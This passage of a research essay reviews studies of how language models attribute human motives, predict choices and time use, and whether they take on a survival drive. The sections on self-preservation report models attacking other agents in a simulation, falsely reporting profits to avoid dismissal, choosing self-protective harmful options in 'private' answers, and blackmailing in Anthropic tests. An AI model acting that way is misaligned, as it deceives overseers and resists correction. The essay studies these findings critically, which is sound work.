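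The result is less reassuring about attachment, which belongs to the level with the lowest average. Yong and colleagues suggest that text often expresses the need for love and belonging only implicitly or ambiguously, which is a narrower version of the worry that pretraining corpora underrepresent basic drives. They didn't test this explanation, and questions about relationships may be harder for everyone.

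Some of the physiological scenarios are also very easy. In one, a college student with two part-time jobs looks through reviews for a cheap brunch, chooses a diner known for its large breakfasts, orders a big platter and "devours" it. Most readers would easily see that she was hungry. A harder test would ask why she had snapped at her flatmate an hour earlier. The six answers also always include the right motive, so a model never has to come up with it unaided, which experiments by Chlapanis and colleagues suggest is harder.

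The way the researchers built the test also limits what can be concluded from it. Language models wrote the questions from invented personas, Amazon reviews and blog posts, and these models included versions of Llama and Qwen that were later tested. The researchers then spent about six minutes correcting each question by hand. Fifteen people with an average age of 23.7 checked the answers, and their consensus matched the intended answer for 93% of the questions. Requiring a consensus favours motives that are easy to recognise over mixed or hidden ones. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

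Yong and colleagues found that when GPT-4o erred, it was often too rational or too idealistic about people. In one scenario, a country singer with strong local ties is touring barbecue restaurants in Texas. Asked what she would do next, GPT-4o chose a concert to raise money for local causes, while the consensus answer was that she would write a ballad about her experiences. Asking models to reason step by step made most of them less accurate, and GPT-4o's score fell to 76.3%.

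### A whistleblower's motives

The same idealism appears in a scenario where people's opinions are more divided. Dr Schmitt, a hospital doctor, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues had two groups, of 125 and 742 people, read one of these versions. Participants rated Dr Bauer's character and their agreement with 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives, on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements covered duty, wanting to help others, self-interest and hostility, such as wanting to humiliate someone.

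In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave the same task to five models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how much higher average ratings were when Dr Bauer reported the fraud than when Dr Bauer kept quiet. The human figures come from the smaller group.

| Rating | People | Range across five models |
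|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | -0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | -0.80 | -3.07 to -0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | -0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both judged a doctor who reported fraud to have better character than one who stayed silent, but they disagreed about the doctor's motives. People thought the doctor who reported was no more motivated to help others than the silent one, and somewhat more likely to want to hurt Dr Schmitt. All five models rated the doctor who reported as more motivated to help, and three also rated that doctor as less hostile.

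Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, repeated the task with newer models, mainly Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model whose internal numbers are open to researchers. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma's ratings for wanting to help were 0.87 to 1.16 points above people's, and its ratings for self-interest were 0.87 to 1.24 points below. Its hostility ratings were 0.47 to 0.97 points below people's in all four versions. But Gemma rated the silent doctor lower than people did even on duty and wanting to help, so it didn't judge everyone more kindly than people did.

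Wu and Shi also tested four of Anthropic's Claude models in October 2026: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four rated the doctor who reported as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. The hostility gap ranged from a negligible 0.08 points to 1.71. The earlier study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so the pattern has persisted through at least two years of new models.

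Ratings require a model to score every motive on the list. Wu and Shi used a similar story to see which motives come up without a list. It was about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues had given customers misleading advice. In Brotzeller's original study, 201 people explained Stephan's behaviour in their own words, and between 8.5% and 16.3% of them, depending on the version, named a hostile motive such as revenge. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version, and 0% to 1% of its answers named a hostile motive.

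When Wu and Shi then added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, hostile motives appeared in 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair produced them in at most 7%. Gemma could evidently connect a grudge with revenge, but it almost never suggested revenge when the story gave no reason for it. People did so fairly often with no more information.

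People and models also differed about why Stephan kept quiet. Concern for others was mentioned by 53% of people, possibly because they thought he was protecting his colleagues. All of Gemma's answers mentioned self-interest, and only 13% mentioned concern for others. Some of these differences may come from the method, since people answered an open question in German while Gemma completed an English sentence that already contained "he wanted to". Another language model sorted all the answers into categories. Its results for the human answers closely matched the original researchers' overall, but it labeled answers as duty more often than they did.

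None of the four motives is a basic drive, so the study is only indirect evidence about hunger or fear. Someone who keeps quiet about fraud may well be afraid of losing a job, but the survey contains no statement about fear. The study does show that a model can recognise a motive when a story points to it and still leave it out when the story doesn't, which is how models would usually miss everyday hunger and tiredness.

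### Missing malice and exaggerated virtue

A low rating for hostility could mean that the model's internal state contains little sign of hostility, or that it does contain one but the model's answer doesn't reflect it. To distinguish these possibilities, Wu and Shi wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, identical except for the sentence that explains why the person acted. They used these to train a probe for each motive, a simple statistical program that detects the motive from Gemma's internal state.

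They compared the probe's reading just before Gemma answered a survey item with the rating Gemma gave. Both are on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite motive. The first number in each cell is for a report to the compliance office and the second is for one to the authorities.

| Motive | Internal reading | Rating |
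|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69, 0.66 | 1.18, 1.26 |
| Wanting to help others | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Self-interest | -0.11, -0.15 | -0.15, -0.17 |
| Hostility | 0.10, 0.16 | -0.02, 0.01 |

For self-interest and hostility, the internal readings were about as low as Gemma's ratings, so the ratings do not seem to have left much out. For duty and wanting to help, the ratings were far higher than the internal readings. Gemma even rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people explicitly described as acting out of duty.

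These are different faults. Suppose two people write job references for the same candidate. One never noticed that the candidate was often late, so her reference doesn't mention it. The other considers the candidate average but writes "outstanding". An employer who knows that the second referee exaggerates can discount his praise, but that kind of adjustment can't supply the information missing from the first reference. The employer would have to show the first referee an attendance record and ask again, which is roughly what the sentence about Stephan's grudge did for Gemma.

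The difference would also matter for basic drives. Suppose a model attributes a nurse's mistake to her attitude when she was exhausted. If the model's internal state represented her exhaustion, developers could correct its answers by comparing them with human ones. If it didn't, they would have to add a cue, such as the length of her shift, or change what the model learns. Nobody appears to have used this kind of probe to look for tiredness or hunger.

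Wu and Shi also tried to correct the ratings by changing Gemma's internal numbers directly, but no single adjustment reproduced the human answers. Pushing the numbers towards the pattern for hostile texts raised the hostility ratings to the human level, but it also raised the ratings for self-interest and the already too high ratings for wanting to help. Pushing them away from the pattern for duty had little effect until the change was large, and then the duty rating fell abruptly.

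The internal readings call for caution. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that made Dr Bauer and Dr Schmitt rivals for a job, the self-interest rating rose by 0.50 but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The rating must have reflected something the probe missed, so a low reading doesn't prove that a motive is absent. For hostility, the estimated gap between reading and rating is right at the edge of its margin of error, so a little concealment is still possible. Researchers outside Anthropic can't read the Claude models' internal numbers in this way, so the causes may be different in those models.

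### Predicting what people choose

None of this can show who is right about Dr Bauer, who is fictional. The human ratings are opinions, and the raters may be too suspicious. The questions from Yong and colleagues likewise measure agreement with a consensus. To find out whether a model is accurate, researchers have to compare its predictions with what real people did.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models, in 2024, to predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems from a large dataset of human choices. A typical problem offers a choice between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. They also calculated which option had the higher expected value, meaning the average payout if someone took the same gamble many times. A perfectly rational gambler, in this narrow sense, would always choose that option.

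When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rational choice but only 0.61 with what people actually chose. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with the rational choice. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were erratic and sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about humans were.

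People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used an older study in which participants saw which bundle of sweets someone had picked and judged how strongly the choice showed that the person liked a particular sweet. The participants' judgments had a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions of a theory that treats the chooser as rational, and GPT-4o's judgments had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants'. Models may therefore have learned how people expect others to behave rather than how people actually behave. Liu and colleagues point out that this could make a model seem human to its users even when it predicts people badly.

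Another version of the experiment replaced the sweets with electric shocks, so the choices were about avoiding pain. GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87, and the other four models also did worse than with sweets. This is one of the few results that directly involves a basic drive, but it doesn't mean that models underrate pain, because the puzzles are harder to think through when every option is unpleasant. People also followed the rational theory less closely in this version.

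Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, while the most advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. But these were the models' own answers rather than predictions about people, so we can't tell from them whether current models still overestimate how rational people are.

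### Dividing up a day

Sleep is easier to measure than hostility, because time-use surveys record how much people sleep. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the age, sex, race, education and income of each of 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey. The models had to divide each person's 1,440-minute day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else.

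On average, the real people spent 578 minutes of the day on sleep and personal care, 349 on other activities, 266 on leisure and 247 on work. Their days varied a great deal, while the models produced much the same schedule for almost everyone, often in round numbers. The models allotted reasonable time to sleep but often cut other activities to almost nothing.

The models may have allotted too little time to eating, a basic need. The federal survey doesn't count meals as personal care, so eating presumably falls under "other", along with cooking, housework and looking after children. If so, the models gave a reasonable amount of time to the activities the prompt named and too little to those it didn't. But "other" is a vague label, and a person filling in the same form might well underestimate it too.

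Qi and colleagues focused more on how personal circumstances change how people use their time. Married people spent less time on work, leisure and sleep than single people, compared with other activities. GPT-4o instead gave married people slightly more sleep and work. Giving it published research on marriage and time use brought its pattern for married people much closer to the real one. The same research made DeepSeek-V3's pattern, which had been fairly accurate, much worse. However, the prompt they published doesn't include the person's marital status, so it is unclear what the models' differences between married and single people reflect.

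The comparison is not entirely fair. The survey recorded what people did on one particular day, and at least a quarter of them did no work that day, probably because many of these days were weekends. The prompt asked for "a typical day" and told the model to maximise happiness, which few people manage in practice. Both instructions encourage tidy schedules. The prompt's opening instruction also lists the activities as "work, leisure, and other" and omits sleep, although the question that follows includes it.

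### Whether the cause is text or post-training

The third premise is that text causes models' inaccurate picture of people, but post-training could produce much the same errors. Raters may prefer charitable explanations to cynical ones, and developers train models not to make hostile remarks about people. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it would help separate the effects of text and post-training. If the base model mentioned revenge as often as people do and the assistant rarely did, post-training would be the cause. If neither mentioned it much, the cause would lie in the text or in how models learn from it. Post-training may also correct some errors and create others.

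The largest comparison of this kind, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that real people made in games. The people bargained over money, haggled over prices, decided whether to trust a seller, or played repeated games in which they could cooperate or betray each other. For each decision, the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to each option with what the person did.

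Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons. The advantage remained when both versions received the same prompt, and when the prompt told the model to assume a selfish or emotional player. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models to predict what people approve of rather than what they do. In a long negotiation, for instance, someone may turn down a good offer because an earlier one was insulting. If they are right, base models learn a good deal about spite and retaliation from text, and post-training makes models worse at using that knowledge.

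However, post-trained models did better in simpler situations, by about four to one in games with a single round and about two to one in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. The lottery result bears on two possible reasons Liu and colleagues give for why models expect too much rationality. Editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from published text, and human raters may reward answers that match their own overly rational view of others. If post-training were the main cause, we might expect base models to predict lottery choices better, but they did worse. This is only weak evidence that edited text is the main cause, because base models could do worse for many reasons, and the games experiment didn't let models reason step by step.

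If models underestimate hostility, their training text is probably not the cause. Newspapers give homicide and terrorism far more space than their share of deaths, and fiction is full of schemers and traitors. A model that judged people by how often malice appears in text should be more suspicious than people are. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a study of role-play, found that models played characters less convincingly the less moral the characters were. They had most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, often replacing subtle malice with crude aggression. The paper suggests that safety training causes this, which seems plausible because the training text contains many villains.

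But the one direct comparison for hostile motives doesn't support that explanation. Wu and Shi also ran the base version of Gemma on the whistleblower scenario. Its ratings were of little use because it gave nearly the same number to texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite. Its internal readings for hostility were more usable. If post-training had removed a strong signal of hostility, these readings should have been higher than the post-trained version's, but they were not.

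The comparison is limited because the hostility probe passed the researchers' checks at only two points in the base model, and the probes for self-interest and wanting to help passed at none. It also can't explain the exaggerated virtue. Wu and Shi say their measurements don't show where the excess duty comes from. They found it mainly in the answers, which post-training could explain at least as well as pretraining text could.

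Novels and newspapers are full of malice, but writers usually explain it, which may be why the signal of hostility is weak. A novelist who makes an informer spiteful normally mentions the stolen promotion or the affair. A model trained on such stories could learn to expect malice only after a grudge, which is how Gemma behaved. In real life, people have to guess at motives without a narrator. This is speculation, but text could distort a model's picture of a motive even while mentioning it constantly. Hunger might follow the same pattern if writers give it as a reason mainly after saying that someone has missed a meal.

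An inexpensive experiment could test this. Wu and Shi collected completions of "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" only from the post-trained version of the model, though the prompt also suits a base model. Researchers could give both versions that prompt and others, such as "She left the party early because", then compare the answers with the reasons people give for leaving parties. If tiredness was rare in the post-trained version's answers but common in the base model's, post-training would be the likelier cause. Base models did slightly better on the open-ended task set by Chlapanis and colleagues, which already hints at post-training as the cause.

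## Whether models take on a survival drive from human writing

A model could represent human drives in detail, and weigh them sensibly, without having any itself. But some researchers worry that human writing describes self-preservation so often that models trained on it learn to protect themselves.

One argument that models do take on a survival drive is evolutionary. Natural selection shaped all human writers, and it favoured people who looked after themselves and their relatives. Employees, for example, may work hard for a firm and wish it well, but very few would die for it. A base model learns to continue text by such people, so along with their grammar it would pick up their self-interest, which post-training would then have to deal with.

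In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls it a plausible hypothesis that models absorb people's typical goals by completing their text, "including to preserve themselves". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), from the same research programme, explains how this could happen. A model trained on the writing of many kinds of people can imitate any of them, and the prompt influences which. Many of those people would try to preserve themselves if they were in an AI system's position, possibly by deceiving others.

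Masumori and Ikegami (2025) make the boldest claim that models take on a survival drive from human writing, in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* They argue that human text is "permeated with survival-oriented reasoning patterns" and that models learn them as part of what it means to act rationally.

A model might predict what frightened people do without protecting itself, and none of the three versions rules this out. Evidence on whether models have a survival drive has to come from how they behave when they are threatened themselves.

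### A simulated world in which agents can starve

Masumori and Ikegami put agents, each controlled by a language model, on a 30-by-30 grid. They based the setup on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 by reaching an energy source, and dies if it runs out. Agents can also give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring.

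The instructions include these rules but no goal, not even to stay alive. In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models attacked in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. When the instructions also included "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

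In another test, agents had to fetch treasure from the north of the grid within 20 steps. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe. When the path crossed poison, and the instructions included a warning that stepping on it would soon be fatal, it obeyed in 33.3% of trials.

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the published averages and spreads also fit six trials per condition. Assuming six trials per condition, the results are as follows.

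| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, lethal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

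With so few trials, even the large drop in GPT-4o's attacks is uncertain. If the sentence about a game had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami think the drop suggests that GPT-4o's attacks reflected genuine survival instincts rather than strategic play. But the sentence didn't change the rules or what an attack would achieve. If it could still stop most of the attacks, the instinct behind them was not much like an animal's.

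The prompt also contains hints about what matters. On every turn, it shows the agent its energy, descendants and "Age (steps survived)", then asks for its "thoughts and feelings". A person given the same status report would probably guess that the aim was to survive and multiply.

The poison test has a different problem. Even the models that always obeyed moved only about 7 squares north, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they presumably died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expects to die on the way has good reason to turn back even if it cares only about the treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the more capable models in the test, also walked into the poison every time, which is hard to reconcile with a universal survival instinct.

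Masumori and Ikegami nevertheless conclude that all eight models showed survival-oriented behaviour, because their definition includes sharing and reproducing as well as self-protection. Almost any sensible behaviour would fit a definition this broad. They also didn't compare models trained on different text, so their explanation of where the behaviour comes from is a conjecture.

### Threats of shutdown

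Companies are more likely to replace a language model than to ask it to forage. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models manage a company's accounts and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the two profitable years correctly. In the last of three loss-making years, the models reported a false profit in 14 of 20 runs.

The researchers then used a language model to write 1,000 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance, and people checked them. In each scenario, an AI agent in a crisis has a safe option, which is ethical and legal but may lead to its shutdown, and a risky option, which protects it but may harm society. The researchers asked 20 models for two answers to each scenario, one that users would see and one that would supposedly stay private.

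In the private answers, eight of the 20 models chose the risky option in more than half of the scenarios. GPT-5-Chat did so in 92.7%, compared with 0.9% in its public answers. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did, but it refused to choose in about two thirds of the scenarios.

The private answers may not reveal what guides a model. Asking for a hidden thought alongside a public one suggests a character with something to hide, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out what a model really thinks. When they asked three small models for a single, plain choice, the models chose the risky option in 4% to 8% of scenarios, compared with 14% to 46% in their private answers.

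The researchers looked for a self-preservation trait inside the three small models by identifying a pattern in each model's internal numbers that is associated with self-preserving responses. The pattern was stronger, on average, when a model chose the risky option. Artificially strengthening it made risky choices more common, and weakening it made them less common. The pattern therefore seems to influence the choice, but these results don't show where it came from. Lu and colleagues take no position on whether models have such a personality.

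*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and calls their evidence of self-preservation consistent but weak. One of them tested 16 models in emergencies where a harmful act was the only way to protect the model's goal. Some models justified the act by citing their value to the organisation rather than any interest of their own. The review concludes that such dramatic scenarios can't yet distinguish a strategy of self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the scenario triggers.

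### Fear and motivation inside models

Animals depend heavily on fear to survive, and researchers can now look for something that plays a similar role in a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They then compared the model's internal numbers to find a pattern specific to each emotion, much as Lepori and colleagues did with probable and impossible events.

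The pattern for fear responds to danger even when nobody mentions being afraid. In one set of prompts, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the pattern for "terrified" became stronger, although the user was still cheerful. The model was evidently representing the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

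Changing these patterns changes what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities, then scored its preference for each activity with the system used to rank chess players. Strengthening the pattern for "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, while strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. They also report that, in safety tests, emotion patterns influence how often Claude blackmails people, flatters them or cheats on tasks.

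However, the patterns mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. The researchers found no sign of a lasting mood of the assistant's own, and they stress that the patterns don't imply any feeling. Claude's pattern for fear seems to depend on what the text is about at that point, whereas a frightened animal stays frightened for a while after the predator has left.

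Such patterns probably originate in pretraining. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested five base models and four assistants made from them. Strengthening the patterns for calm, hostility, happiness and desperation had the expected effect in all nine models. This is consistent with models learning emotion concepts from text, although the paper did not test fear.

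A simpler approach is to ask models what motivates them. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two rounds. Models rated coding tasks high and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, low. In separate sessions, they tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher.

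The researchers also asked for separate ratings of interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. Interest, challenge and value rose and fell together, and this group reflected wanting to do the task. Mastery and fear formed a second group, closer to feeling able to do it. Fear here means something like a student's nerves before an exam, and none of the questions concerned survival or bodily needs.

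Models reported more motivation when the prompt promised them $1,000 and were more likely to choose the task that came with the money. A language model can't spend $1,000, so these answers probably reflect how people respond to money. The offer may also have signalled that the user considered the task important, which an assistant has good reason to take into account.

### Four explanations for self-preservation

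Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why a model might act to preserve itself. A model may imitate text in which people or machines try to survive. It may infer that it can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, an argument associated with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. It may be playing a role that the prompt suggests. Or post-training may have rewarded the behaviour, perhaps by accident.

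| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of text | The behaviour appears in base models and changes when the training text changes |
| Survival as a means to a goal | It depends on having a goal that shutdown would prevent, and disappears when a successor would pursue the same goal |
| Role-play | It changes with cues that make no difference to what the model stands to gain or lose |
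| Post-training | It becomes more common during post-training and depends on what that training rewards |

The best evidence for imitation comes from an experiment that changed the training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. They gave the models questions with two actions to choose from, one acceptable and one that would help an AI preserve itself, gain resources or pursue some other aim of its own. The base model trained on ordinary text chose the unacceptable action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

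The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions about topics the invented documents hadn't covered. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the unacceptable action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Adding documents in which AI systems behave badly had much less effect. It raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the topics those documents covered and made no difference on the others. Choosing at random between two actions would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text wasn't strongly inclined towards self-preservation. The questions cover deception and flattery as well as survival.

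Tice and colleagues changed what the models read about AI but left in most of what people write about their own survival. Their experiment is therefore evidence that models imitate stories about machines, but not that they inherit a survival drive from human writing in general. In a statement reported in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company similarly said that the original source of blackmail by its models was internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

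Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would test whether models take on a survival drive from human writing. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without passages in which people struggle to stay alive, while keeping text about AI the same in both. If the second model resisted shutdown less, those passages would be at least partly responsible for the first model's resistance. Removing them would be difficult, though, because so much fiction and history involves people trying not to die.

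*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats imitation as a secondary concern. It expects self-preservation mainly because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly argues that self-preserving behaviour in existing experiments can be a side effect of pursuing goals competently, and that none of the experiments demonstrates a drive comparable to an animal's.

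Some results fit this explanation. When Lu and colleagues reminded the three small models that a shut-down system can't complete its mission, risky choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4% in one model and roughly doubled in the other two. This reminder had a larger effect than telling the models how valuable they were or asking them to put long-term benefits first. But its wording also included a warning that they would become an "inactive, useless entity", which resembles a film line, so role-play could have contributed.

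The goal explanation also predicts that better planners should protect themselves more, but the evidence is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models in the same family tended to make more risky choices in private, but the largest Llama model made fewer than the two smaller ones. In the treasure test, several of the more capable models were the most likely to accept death.

A better test would be to tell a model that its replacement will have the same goal. If the model values survival only as a means to that goal, it should have little reason to resist, because its replacement will continue the work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the related point that the "self" an AI system preserves could be its set of goals rather than one copy of the program. Few people would accept death because a colleague could take over their projects, so a model that had copied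 the human fear of death should still resist.

Role-play best explains why small changes in wording matter so much. GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking when the prompt mentioned a game, and small models made more risky choices when the prompt asked for a private thought. Neither change gave the model more to gain by surviving. However, mentioning a game had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the explanation fits some models better than others.

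Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, combine role-play with imitation. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people and fictional machines, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's answer with a phrase about a secret goal, the model completed it with making paperclips, a famous example from writing about dangerous AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this account explains.

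Post-training seems to better explain why the behaviour persists or disappears than where it came from. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes blackmail largely to a tendency from pretraining that the company's own training failed to remove, rather than to training that accidentally rewarded it. In a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, harmful behaviour declined slightly and then levelled off, whereas accidental rewards should have made it more common. However, a small model may not behave like a large one, and the company was assessing its own methods.

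Later changes to training had a much larger effect. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs of one test, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced an experimental model's rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but adding reasoning about values to the same examples reduced it to 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic warns that success on one test may not carry over to very different situations, so a model that scores zero could still have some tendency to self-preservation.

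The explanations can all be partly true. Text probably supplies the pattern, the prompt often determines whether it appears, and post-training can make it much rarer. The evidence that models imitate stories about AI is much stronger than the evidence that they imitate writing about ordinary human survival. The explanation that models preserve themselves as a means to a goal has the least direct support so far, but it would matter most if models became better at long-term planning, because changing the stories they are trained on wouldn't remove the incentive.

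### Dramatic threats and ordinary needs

A model could easily take on a survival drive from human writing and still neglect basic drives such as hunger, though the two seem contradictory. Writers overreport danger, so a message that an AI system will be shut down at five o'clock resembles the start of many stories, which usually continue with a struggle. But the model may leave lunch out of a plan for a training day, because the request doesn't resemble a story about hunger.

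The work on emotions suggests how this might happen inside a model. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent hunger and fatigue, but note that assistants rarely express such states outside role-play. If emotion patterns depend on the passage the model is processing, a dangerous scene will activate the pattern for fear, while a spreadsheet of shift times may activate nothing related to tiredness. A survival drive copied from stories would therefore do little to help a model notice what people need on an ordinary day.

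In one prompt from the same study, the user states the need outright. They plan to save money on a hotel by driving through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called this a risky decision and said the dangers outweighed the savings. The hospital manager's request for a cheap rota would be a harder test because it never mentions sleep.

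## What goes wrong when learned values omit a need

The fourth premise is that a system learning values from text relies on how text portrays people. If text gives too little weight to rest, such a system might count the hospital manager's cheap rota as a success, however tired it left the nurses. The damage varies greatly with how much a value-learning plan relies on text and what the text omits.

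### Proposals to learn values from text

In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, proposed teaching machines values through stories in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*. They rejected hand-written lists of values for much the same reason as Soares. Riedl said in Vice's *AI can learn values from reading* that human culture has no user manual, but that stories contain many examples of moral and immoral behaviour.

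They expected stories to supply more than morals. R&D World's *Reading robots may learn society's ways* quotes their list, which includes social protocols, strategies for coping with adversity and "commonly shared knowledge". But Gordon and Van Durme expect writers to leave out commonly shared knowledge.

Quixote, the system in Harrison and Riedl's *Learning From Stories* (2016), avoids some of this problem because it learns from stories collected from a crowd of contributors, not from ordinary fiction. An earlier program, Scheherazade, works out from such stories which events normally happen and in what order. Quixote then turns this sequence into rewards for a machine that learns by trial and error. Announcing the work, Georgia Tech (2016) gave the example of a robot that has to collect a prescription as fast as possible. Without Quixote, the robot would learn to rob the pharmacy because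 that is quickest. Quixote rewards it for waiting in line and paying instead.

Someone describing a pharmacy visit step by step will probably mention the queue, which a novelist would skip, but may not explain why the customer needs the medicine. If a child is having an asthma attack, a robot collecting the medicine should ask to go to the front, but it has no reason to if it has learned only the normal steps. Georgia Tech described this method of teaching robots through stories as a primitive first step, best for robots with a limited purpose.

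In a later project, Nahian, Frazier and colleagues trained models on *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational children's comic strip about good behaviour. The strip may state obvious facts more often than writing for adults does, but it presumably deals more with sharing toys than with needing sleep.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives text a smaller role. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles, which he summarises in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he said that reading could supply a "general prior", meaning a starting estimate of what people want. Novels show characters making choices and sometimes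 give their motives. The machine would then adjust the estimate for each person it worked with, for example after learning that someone is vegan.

In his 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell warns "that books are very biased". His plan also uses evidence from behaviour, which could correct this bias, so the fourth premise is true of a system like Quixote but looks false of Russell's. Whether it is false depends on how much of the bias that evidence can correct.

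### The mathematics of leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when a system pursues only some of the things people care about. Economists study similar situations as principal-agent problems, in which someone acts on another person's behalf but may not serve that person's interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats an incompletely defined objective as a standard case of this problem in AI.

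The model describes the state of the world, s, using L attributes that people care about, such as sleep, friendship and achievement. It makes five assumptions.

- People's welfare, U(s), is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
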